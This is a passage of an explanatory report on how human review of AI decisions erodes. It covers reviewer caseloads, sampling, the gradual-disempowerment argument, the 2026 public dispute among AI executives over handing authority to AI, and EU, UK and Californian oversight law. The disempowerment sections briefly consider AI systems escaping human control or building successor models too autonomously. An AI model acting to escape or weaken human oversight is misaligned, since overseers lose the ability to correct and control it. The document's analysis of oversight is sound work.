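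The study used simulated cases, compared the system with individual physicians rather than specialist teams, and did not measure patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the system's assessments with those of physicians. An earlier study there, also in *Science*, used actual emergency cases. In that study, an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

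*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial from the same year in which doctors consulted an AI either before or after forming their own opinion. Both groups diagnosed better than doctors using conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

Alternatively, the AI can review the person's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions, then saw an AI's answer and its sources and could change their answers. With this advice, they corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and abandoned 23 of their 521 right ones (4.4%), which raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. By the same arithmetic as for the claims reviewer, the advice would have done net harm only if they had abandoned more than 110 right answers (21%). An insurer could similarly let its reviewers decide first and have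 the AI flag decisions that differ from its own. Reviewers would keep forming their own judgements, but the company would lose most of the time that AI saves.

### Better uses of a reviewer's time

Reviewers can also spend less time per file and review better. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a ruling against someone who had not responded to a lawsuit. Those who had an AI assistant that cited the relevant documents were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster. The earlier caseload model assumed that faster review misses more errors, which need not be true if the AI searches the documents and leaves the judgment to the person. As a caution, Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate.

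People can also review fewer cases and choose them better. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) shows mathematically that, to get the most cases right, people with limited time should review those whose predicted probability is closest to 50%, provided the system's probabilities are accurate. An experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) supports the idea. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and people 75.1%, so having people review everything would probably have made the results worse. But on the cases where the AI was unsure, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using people's answers for those cases and the AI's for the rest gave better results than using the AI alone.

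This gain is not guaranteed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar division of work on a wider range of tasks, and accuracy rose only from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. People were right on less than a third of the items the AI got wrong, or 8.9% of all items. The AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence was a poor guide to where people could help. The participants were recruited from a paid survey site, and the questions were often highly technical. Experts would presumably have caught more of the AI's mistakes, but their employer would still have to know which cases to give them.

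### What discretion is for besides accuracy

The accuracy argument assumes that everyone agrees on what a right decision is. This was nearly true for the bail judges, because the law required them to consider only the risk of misconduct. It isn't true in many other jobs, and the Virginia judges' leniency towards young defendants may be an example. Discretion also serves several purposes that a count of right and wrong decisions doesn't measure, and some of them don't require a person to read every file.

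One purpose of review is to notice errors that repeat, and checking a sample carefully does this better than checking everything quickly. Human reviewers make different mistakes from one another, but an AI that misreads a clause will misread it for every customer. Suppose an update causes the insurance company's AI to refuse two valid claims a day for the same bad reason, among its 200 daily refusals. Each of the ten hurried reviewers will see about four of these files in a month. At two minutes a file, each will probably notice fewer than one. A colleague whose only job is to read 20 randomly chosen refusals a day will also see about four in a month, but with 21 minutes for each, she will probably notice three or four, which is enough to recognise a pattern.

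The sample has to include cases that the AI does not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food benefits, compares reviewing only the cases an AI flags with also reviewing some of the others. If the AI finds every error it is capable of finding, 21 jurisdictions reach the target for payment errors with the narrower review and 27 with the broader one. Only ordinary review can find the types of error that the AI cannot detect. An insurer that followed the mathematics and sent reviewers only the cases in which the AI was uncertain would never discover a clause that the AI misreads with full confidence.

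Exceptions are harder to handle when a person reviews only a sample of decisions. A customer may have missed a deadline because she was in a coma, and the form may have no box for that. If the colleague reads one refusal in ten, she will miss nine out of ten such customers, and a later correction to the rules may not help a customer whose situation never comes up again. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that supervising a system from above "sees individual harm late". The most accurate bail judges did well because of facts that the algorithm did not have, and an AI can't use a fact it never received to flag a file as unusual. Under sampling, exceptions will therefore still be caught only if customers can easily reach a person who has the time to listen and the power to change the decision, and a right of appeal that hardly anyone uses is a poor substitute for that.

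A person who has lost a claim may also want someone to explain the decision and take responsibility for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a requirement that a system's behaviour be traceable to a human who understood it and could influence it. A reviewer who approved a refusal in two minutes formally meets this requirement, but can tell the customer little beyond what the AI wrote. A manager who sets the rules can explain why the company refuses a certain kind of claim, but may know nothing about this customer's. The company could do better than either by making one person responsible for each complaint, with enough time to read the file and the authority to pay. This wouldn't require a person to review every claim beforehand, but the explanation would come after the refusal, when the customer may already have gone without the money.

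Finally, people need to be able to change the system's goals. After a flood, an insurer might decide to pay small claims on thin evidence because its customers have lost their paperwork. Individual reviewers could do this one file at a time, but whoever sets the policy can do it for everyone in an afternoon. Ending case-by-case review therefore does less harm to this purpose than to any other, and may even help it, since the policy applies to all customers alike.

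People keep discretion over AI decisions only if those who set the policy know enough to see when it needs changing. Xu and colleagues argue that judging whether an AI does what people want requires human input, particularly in unfamiliar situations where the AI cannot reliably judge this itself. They also warn that an AI checking another AI may share its blind spots. A manager who has not read a claim in five years and sees only a monthly accuracy figure has the authority to change the policy's aims but little reason to consider doing so. Reading a sample of files would help her notice when they need changing.

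### A reduction that researchers tested first

In Sweden, two radiologists traditionally read every mammogram. Researchers there asked whether one would be enough for most women if an AI helped. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to the traditional method or the AI-supported one between April 2021 and December 2022. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

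The researchers judged the change mainly by interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening has found nothing and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some of these are cancers the radiologists missed. Under the protocol, the new method would count as no worse only if the data ruled out an increase of more than 20%. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a fall of 12%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%, so the method narrowly met the 20% limit, and the trial does not prove that it prevents interval cancers.

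Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, with no increase in false alarms. ICT Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis had found a 44% fall in the radiologists' reading workload. This reduction in human review does not appear to have made screening less accurate.

When review shrinks because expectations have risen, nobody runs a comparison like this one. The claims reviewers went from 20 files a day to 200 without a control group kept at the old pace. Nobody had decided how many extra wrong refusals would be too many, or who would answer customers' questions. An office might still end up with about the right amount of review by luck, but it would have no way of knowing. It would also have no earlier measurement to compare against when the AI was updated or a new kind of claim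 arrived. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers falls in between, since it compared people with the automatic check, though in an artificial setting.

In such a trial, an insurer would find errors harder to detect than the Swedish researchers did, because a missed cancer usually becomes apparent, whereas a customer who is wrongly refused often gives up. The company would have to ask independent experts to decide a random sample of claims again. If about 5% of decisions are wrong and the company wants to rule out a rise of more than a fifth, to above 6%, it needs roughly 7,500 files from each group to have an 80% chance of doing so when the two methods are equally good. At 20 minutes a file, reviewing both groups would take about 5,000 hours, or three experts working for a year. A large insurer that hopes to save the wages of dozens of reviewers could afford this, but a small one would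 have to settle for ruling out only a larger rise in errors or share the cost with other insurers.

Even a good trial covers only the procedure tested. A Swedish radiologist who now reads most scans alone could get used to the AI's low risk scores, and her clinic could start to expect more scans an hour from her. Human review would then shrink again, this time without a trial, and the clinic would find out whether more cancers were being missed only if it kept counting interval cancers.

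## Whether many small losses of discretion could add up to a loss of human control

An insurer whose reviewers approve nearly everything is mainly a problem for its own customers. If reviewers at most companies and public offices did the same, people in general might lose their influence over the economy and the state. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, described a similar worry at a Federal Reserve event in July 2025. According to The Washington Times (2025), he imagined people relying on AI systems they could not really understand, and society drifting in a strange direction as a result "without a drop of malevolence from anyone".

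### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops this worry into a full argument. It argues that large institutions serve people's interests fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on people to do the work. A company that mistreats everyone will eventually run out of staff, and a government needs citizens who earn money it can tax. As AI takes over more labour and judgement, institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them.

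Competition keeps the process going. A company that insists on strict human oversight may have higher costs than a rival that lets AI decide, and so may have to reduce that oversight or lose business. Each step can be sensible for the company that takes it. The argument does not require an AI that seeks power, or anyone who wants people to lose influence.

Kulveit and colleagues expect changes in the economy, culture and the state to reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, and a government that relies on taxes from AI companies can more easily ignore its citizens. People would then struggle to protect their place in the economy through politics, because their political influence would be shrinking too. The researchers also presented the argument in *Position*, a 2025 paper at the International Conference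 on Machine Learning. They propose ways to measure the process but do not measure it.

An expectation ratchet could make an institution less dependent on human judgement even if everyone keeps their job, whereas most of the argument concerns AI replacing people. In the earlier caseload model, the claims reviewer corrected about one file in 57 when she read 20 a day, and about one in 260 when she read 200. At the faster pace, the company would make nearly the same decisions without her, but employment statistics would not reflect her reduced influence because she would still have her job.

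In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) expect a similar intermediate stage, in which people compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If a team works faster because its members simply pass on the AI's judgements, it could take business from more careful people long before anyone automates the whole job.

### How one office could affect a society

Even if a ratchet operated at the insurance company, it would need some way to spread to other firms. The most obvious way is competition, and the strength of that pressure depends on how much review costs. Suppose a reviewer costs the insurer $400 a day. Each file then costs $20 to review at the old pace and $2 at the new one. If one customer in ten files a claim each year, close review adds $1.80 to the yearly cost of a policy. Few people would change insurers to save that much, so a company that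 kept close review could survive.

The pressure would be stronger in software, where an extra day of review can delay a product. It would also be stronger if hurried reviewers let the AI refuse more valid claims. Wrongly refusing one $2,000 claim would save the insurer as much as reviewing 111 files quickly. But a large enough fine for underpaying customers could remove that incentive without slowing anyone down.

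Competitors can also agree to hold back. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, within a nine-hour period on September 12, 2026, the four biggest AI labs all endorsed slower development. This is some evidence that competition doesn't rule out restraint. However, endorsing a slower pace is easier than slowing down, and four labs can coordinate more easily than thousands of employers.

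A shared supplier could spread the change without any competition. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it changed how people at many companies approved an agent's actions, often without their managers deciding anything. A shared model can also repeat the same mistake at every company that uses it. If five employers each have a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good job applicant, and their mistakes are independent, all five will reject her about once in three million cases. If they all use the same model, the chance that all five reject her could be close to 5%.

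This link is the best documented, but it also makes the change easier to reverse, because a supplier can restore an old default in an afternoon. A regulator also has to deal with only a few suppliers rather than every office that uses their products.

Officials who use the same kind of tools could weaken a more important safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments depend on staff who have some discretion and can refuse orders. Suppose a government unlawfully orders its staff to end benefits in 100,000 cases within ten working days. It needs 500 officials if each handles 20 files a day, but 50 if each handles 200. If each official independently has a 1% chance of refusing and alerting a court, the chance that at least one does so is over 99% with 500 officials and about 40% with 50. If the 50 officials barely read the files and each has a 0.2% chance of refusing and alerting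 a court, the chance that at least one does so falls to about 10%.

These figures are only a rough guide, because real officials talk to one another and a computer system leaves records that investigators can search. The evidence on how officials behave is also mixed, since Spanish police rarely changed an automatic risk score but Virginia judges relied on their risk scores less over time.

The last step is a shortage of people able to object. An insurer that has cut its reviewers can hire some from competitors. But if its competitors have made the same cuts, all the insurers would have to train newcomers at once, with few experienced people to teach them. One company could repair its loss in months, but a whole industry might need years. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears a more extreme version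 in which nobody understands finance, politics or science within 20 years.

However, the evidence that workers lose such skills is thin, and people don't need a reviewer's training to object. The patients and families who sued UnitedHealth had to know that care had been denied and suspect that the nH Predict software was involved, but they didn't have to understand the software better than its makers. It is harder to suspect software when the refusal comes from a person who appears to have made the decision.

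### Evidence from AI users

Sharma and colleagues carried out the first large-scale study of disempowerment in conversations with an AI assistant. They used an automated system to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs that a user might form false beliefs, hand over a moral judgement, or let the AI make a choice that should have reflected the user's own values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

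The problems were most common in personal matters such as relationships and health. Some users repeatedly asked for complete romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged. A few later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

This low rate is weak evidence about the claims reviewer. The study covered consumer accounts and deliberately did not count deference or lost skills by themselves as disempowerment. A reviewer who approved 200 recommendations unread would count as disempowered only if this gave her false beliefs or led her to act against her own values. The researchers also mostly measured the potential for harm, because a conversation seldom shows what the user did next.

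Sharma and colleagues' data on trends are more worrying but harder to interpret. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know what caused the increase, and different people may have started leaving ratings. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. If people like an exchange that weakens their judgement, they have little reason to complain, though the researchers note that some may want to defer.

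A small survey of 299 employees at UK organisations that had formally introduced AI tools gives more direct evidence about the workplace. Respondents rated how much they deferred to AI, how confident they felt after a brief review, and how difficult they found tasks without AI. Daily users reported these patterns most strongly. But respondents described their own behaviour at a single point in time, and people who find a task difficult may use AI more often for that reason. Some tasks may also need only a brief review. The link to gradual disempowerment is still a hypothesis in the paper, and at most the survey gives a reason to test it.

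Neither study followed a group of workers long enough to see whether deference in one office affected another. For now, the claim that individual behaviour could add up to an effect on society is based on argument rather than direct evidence.

### Whether people could reverse course

Replying to Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. If AI replaced all human work, the owners of the companies and machines would still receive the income, and governments could tax it. The leaders of the most powerful states and AI companies would be few enough to coordinate, and a truthful AI could warn them if they were losing control. Davidson guesses that if AI systems reliably did what people wanted, a loss of power by all humans would be about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration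 of power among a few people.

In the insurance example, the company's owners would keep control while its reviewers and customers lost influence. This is a serious objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control. But most people don't own a large share of an insurer or an AI company, so they could still lose influence.

Davidson also argues that if AI systems shared human aims and made better decisions, people might achieve more of what they wanted by letting AI handle nearly all the work. On this view, people stay in control by choosing the goals, as an insurer does when it decides to be generous after a flood.

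Formal authority over goals, like a reviewer's authority over files, can lose its effect if the people who hold it know too little to judge what the AI proposes. Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument give the example of the British king, who has almost no say over the taxes that officials still collect in his name. Critics answer that English kings gave up their powers after rebellions and an execution, which everyone would have noticed. The example shows that formal authority can outlast real power, but it is poor evidence that people lose power without noticing.

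Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI to represent their political interests. In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit replies that this would help only slightly, because companies and states pursue their own goals. For illustration, he assigns 60% of the world's capacity to act to individuals and 20% each to companies and states. If AI made all three ten times as capable, these shares would stay the same. But if companies and states gained three times as much as individuals, the individuals' share would fall to a third, even though every person had become more capable.

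Voters, courts and regulators could still intervene. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment by noting that people will keep the power to vote, regulate AI and redistribute the gains. Voting can also produce rules that apply to everyone at once, and people have reversed workplace norms more successfully through collective rules than through individual resolve. But courts can be slow, and the lawsuit against UnitedHealth may take four years to reach trial. In that time, an office's caseload norm would more than double at the 5% quarterly growth assumed in the caseload model.

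Small losses of discretion could matter a lot without being permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control is not enough. By this standard, an insurer that could retrain its reviewers within two years has a reversible problem, even though some customers would go without money they were owed in the meantime.

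Jedlička (2026) argues more broadly in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues, like other writers on gradual AI risk, include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that slows or reverses the harm. He objects that people in these scenarios barely resist as society slides towards catastrophe, whereas historically people have interpreted new technologies, organised against them and changed how others used them.

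A simple model shows how much depends on this opposition. Let *d* be the share of important decisions that people approve without meaningful review. Suppose it changes each year according to

$$\frac{dd}{dt} = g\,d\,(1-d) - k\,d$$

The first term is the rate at which organisations copy others that have stopped reviewing closely, and *g* is how strongly they do so. The second is the rate at which voters, courts and regulators restore close review, and *k* is how effectively they do so. With no opposition, *k* is zero and *d* rises towards 100%. If *g* is 0.4 and *k* is 0.3, *d* settles at 25%. If *k* is larger than *g*, close review eventually recovers completely.

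Jedlička is right that leaving out *k* makes disaster look too certain. But Kulveit and colleagues could reply that *k* might shrink as people lose political influence. Nobody has measured either number. Opposition could also cause problems. Jedlička expects that social conflict over AI might produce sudden changes of direction, which may not be improvements.

### Whether the process is too slow to matter

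The norm of answering mobile email developed over years, but AI may not leave that much time. The forecasting group AI Futures Project judged in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers chose to slow down substantially.

If the forecast is right, some slow changes will hardly matter. An insurer whose reviewers would have taken five years to slip into approving AI decisions without checking them might dismiss them all after two. Its customers would then face an explicit decision to automate, which at least someone would have to defend. AI researchers also worry that a powerful system could escape human control altogether, in which case how claims staff review decisions would make little difference.

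Faster AI could also speed up the process. Anthropic changed Claude Code's default within months, and expectations can rise just as quickly when a tool lets people produce several times as much.

Courts and legislatures would not necessarily speed up to match. In the model of opposition, suppose AI triples *g* from 0.4 to 1.2 while *k* stays at 0.3. The share of decisions without meaningful review would then rise from 1% to 12.5% in about three years instead of 32, and eventually settle at 75% instead of 25%. Davidson's suggestion that people could deal with problems as they emerge is much more convincing in the slower case. But he expects AI to help people respond, which would also raise *k*, provided the AI gives them honest advice.

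The loss of discretion matters most inside AI companies because it could happen quickly there. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of its codebase in September. If engineers there approved AI-written code without looking closely, they could let a mistake into the systems used to build the next model. That mistake could affect every later user of the model, while an insurance reviewer's mistake affects one claim. A slow change in the wider economy might matter little by 2028, but a rapid loss of review in a few laboratories could have effects before then.

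Castro reports a related warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that if AI builds successive generations of models too autonomously, the models' abilities could grow faster than people can control them or adapt. Amodei therefore wants people to keep meaningful supervision of the process. This would require engineers to have enough time to judge the work and the authority to stop it.

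### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI leaders began to argue publicly about whether people should deliberately hand over decisions to AI. The Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) described a view among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, pass authority to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so readers cannot tell from it how many employees hold this view.

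The reasoning resembles the case for less human review at an insurer. Supporters argue that if AI could prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, insisting on human control would lead to more deaths. Mills also cited Amodei's February remark that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

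Rival executives, without naming Anthropic, opposed a general handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay" with one. Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and elsewhere called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

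Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he distinguishes letting AI govern, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He sees clear benefits in automating many such tasks but thinks some uses may need to slow down or stop. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

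He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building their products any differently. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with him. All of these executives sell AI and have a commercial reason to reassure the public, so their statements are better evidence of what they want people to believe than of what their companies will do.

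The two sides disagree less than the argument suggests, since both say that people should govern. Amodei's distinction works well for a car but less well for a benefits office, because a government governs partly by deciding thousands of individual cases. Each decision is a task that an AI could complete from beginning to end, but whoever makes all of them largely determines what the law means in practice. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of change, in which AI comes to govern without anyone voting for it.

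The dispute is also evidence against the idea that people would lose control without noticing. It had spread beyond the companies by December, when *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (Marshall, 2026) warned in *Time* that people might soon hand key decisions across society to machines. But a public argument about superintelligence can easily leave out ordinary caseloads, and a manager who raises a reviewer's target from 60 files to 63 would probably not see this as part of the same debate.

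Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks expectations are part of the problem. According to The Harvard Crimson (2026), he said in an October lecture that the industry had largely accepted that AI would take increasing control of governments and companies, and that people had accepted this because they thought it was inevitable, not because they thought it was good. He adapted the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), which he describes as his own view and not OpenAI's.

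In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that an employee of a large AI lab told her rule by AI was not his preferred outcome, but he could see no alternative once superintelligence existed. Teslo had been in San Francisco for only three weeks, so her impression that many people there think this way is weak evidence of how common the belief is.

If the belief that people will lose control of AI anyway is common, it could help to bring about the loss they fear. Jedlička compares such beliefs to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Engineers who hold this belief have less reason to insist on review that slows their work. Open disagreement could weaken the belief, much as a short note corrected most of the misunderstanding about evening emails, but engineers who still had to meet the same deadlines might not review any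 more closely.

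## Laws and workplace checks meant to keep human review real

Several laws already require a person to take part in important automated decisions. These laws work best against a company that removes its reviewers altogether, but they are much harder to apply to an insurance company that keeps its claims reviewer and gives her ten times as many files.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human step in and can contest the decision.

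Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each refusal and approves every one, the insurer can argue that a person made the decision and that the article does not apply.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), narrowed this gap in the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had passed negative information about a woman to a lender, which refused her a loan. SCHUFA would not disclose how it weighted her data, and said that its customers made the decisions. But the German court hearing her case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The CJEU held that a score with such a "determining role" is itself an automated decision. Otherwise nobody could have given the woman an explanation, because the agency officially made no decision and the lender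 did not know how the score worked.

According to the legal commentary website Verfassungsblog (2023), the ruling depends on a factual finding about how closely banks follow the score. A regulator could measure the same thing at an insurer by counting how often reviewers refuse a claim when the AI recommends refusing it. Article 22 is about whether a machine determines the outcome, so it hardly matters here whether reviewers agree because the AI is right or because they are in a hurry. The rate of agreement is therefore a reasonable measure for this purpose, although it is a poor measure of the quality of review.

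The judgment might still do little for the claims reviewer. It concerned a score that one company supplied to another, and courts may treat an insurer's own system differently. Even if they treated it the same way, the insurer would not have to give her more time. For many claims, it could argue that its contract with the customer makes automation necessary, and offer a human hearing to anyone who asks, though few customers probably would. The rules are stricter for health data, which an insurer could use in automated decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

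The wording of Article 22 could also change. The European Commission proposed amending it as part of a wider simplification of digital rules, but EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft from the member states appeared to drop the amendment. The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the EU institutions will negotiate next.

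### Automation bias in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that help select job applicants. The text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and disregard or reverse their output. The Act also names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing and border control.

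An insurer could meet most of these requirements without improving the claims reviewer's position. She can already reject any recommendation, and a notice on her screen could remind her of automation bias, but she would have no more time for each file. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over one's own state (which an exhausted person lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly. Article 14 deals mainly with power and knowledge.

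*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts too much responsibility on providers, the companies that supply AI systems, when the setting where people use a system can also cause automation bias. A provider cannot know, for example, that a customer will expect its staff to review ten times as many files two years after the sale. The Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with suitable competence, training, authority and support, but it sets no limit on their caseload.

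Awareness is also difficult to enforce. A regulator can check that the override button works and that the manual describes automation bias, but neither check shows whether reviewers notice mistakes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle such a requirement. A better test would have reviewers work at their normal pace through files with known mistakes and count how many they catch.

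Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A tenfold rise in caseload would probably not count as a design change, so an older system could stay exempt while human review of its output became a formality. Article 14 may not cover the claims reviewer, because the only insurance uses listed in Annex III are risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

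### The British and Californian tests

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 comes closer to addressing her problem. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", so a signature alone does not make it a human decision. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the data protection regulator, says the reviewer should have the authority to alter the decision, understand the system's limitations and take the relevant data into account. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because every decision should be reviewed this way before it takes effect. Organisations should also keep a record of what the reviewer did.

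A regulator could learn from these records which documents a reviewer opened, for how long, and how often she changed the outcome. If she never opened the medical report, she can't have taken it into account. But the guidance sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload, and a reviewer who keeps a report open for two minutes without reading it could leave the same record as one who reads it.

Many employers may already fail the test. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. After talking with 30 employers, the regulator found that many probably rely on solely automated decisions in recruitment, as quoted by the legal publisher Chambers.

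However, failing it has become less serious. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the ICO describes the new rules as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". For many decisions that involve no health data or other sensitive information, a company can now admit that its AI decides and let people contest the result. This may be better than paying reviewers to approve decisions without really reviewing them. An insurer could also have people read only a sample of refusals closely, as long as it treated the rest as automated.

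California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, is stricter but covers only health insurers' decisions about whether care is medically necessary. Only a physician or another licensed professional with the right expertise, not AI, may deny, delay or change care on that ground, and they must first consider the patient's medical history and circumstances. Insurers can still approve care automatically, which makes sense if wrongful refusals do the most harm.

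California's regulators may inspect the AI tools. They could compare the time a doctor spends on each denial with the length of the patient's records, and check whether the doctor opened them. It would be hard to argue that doctors averaging 1.2 seconds per denial, as at Cigna, had considered each patient's history. An average of four minutes would be harder to judge, because this law sets no minimum review time either.

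### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and concludes that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. People miss the algorithm's mistakes and override it when they shouldn't. The promise of human oversight still reassures the public, so agencies can adopt systems they would otherwise struggle to justify. UnitedHealth's reply to critics of nH Predict, that only physicians can deny coverage, offers similar reassurance. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the person who approved the decision. Green would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it is suitable and that evidence supports the planned oversight, and then to win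 public approval.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) agree in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, but they think better design can reduce this problem. They define oversight as effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a reviewer present is not enough. They also propose having some people monitor the system's results over days or weeks and others enforce the rules, instead of relying on whoever checks individual cases. They present this as a framework, without a trial showing that oversight organised this way prevents more harm.

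Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person can have a role in a decision for reasons other than catching errors, such as treating someone with dignity or taking responsibility. A reviewer might therefore be worth keeping even if she never improved accuracy, but at 200 files a day she has no time for these roles either.

Green's claim about what people can do is also too broad. Staff at the Allegheny County child-abuse hotline, for example, noticed many of the wrong scores. Even a weak rule can be more useful to the public than no rule, because customers who were promised human review can ask a court whether they received it. Green's argument is persuasive against laws that a company can satisfy by employing a reviewer, but much less so against laws that require evidence that the review works.

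### Review times and override rates

That evidence would have to come from the workplace. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into automation and attention to list measures that developers and employers could adopt. They do not test whether the measures work together.

Their cheapest proposal is to track review times, which most software already records. They suggest watching for times that fall while approval rates stay level, and checking whether reviewers spend longer on complicated cases. An 80-page claim should take longer than a three-page one. If both take two minutes, nobody is reading the long one, and practice or clearer files are unlikely to explain the speed.

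Reviewers with a short average time may still be careful. In workshops by Faas and colleagues, experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as focusing on borderline grades. Someone who works this way will have many very short reviews and a few long ones, so a regulator should look at the spread of times as well as the average.

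Mitchell and colleagues warn that tracking is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Cigna's monthly spreadsheet could have revealed hurried reviews, but it put pressure on Debby Day to work faster. An insurer could reduce this risk by giving review times to an independent auditor and not showing them to the team.

Override rates are even easier to collect, but they fall both when the AI improves and when reviewers stop checking. Overload can also raise them. In a study of automatic reminders to doctors, Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that each additional reminder during a patient's visit made doctors about 30% less likely to accept one. As with drug warnings, ignoring a reminder is easier than acting on it.

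Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of files and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its mistakes. If she never rejects a correct recommendation, her override rate is

$$o = e\,c$$

The table shows two ways in which her overrides could drop from six a day to two.

| | At first | The AI improves | The reviewer stops looking closely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors in 200 files | 10 | 3.3 | 10 |
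| Share of errors she catches | 60% | 60% | 20% |
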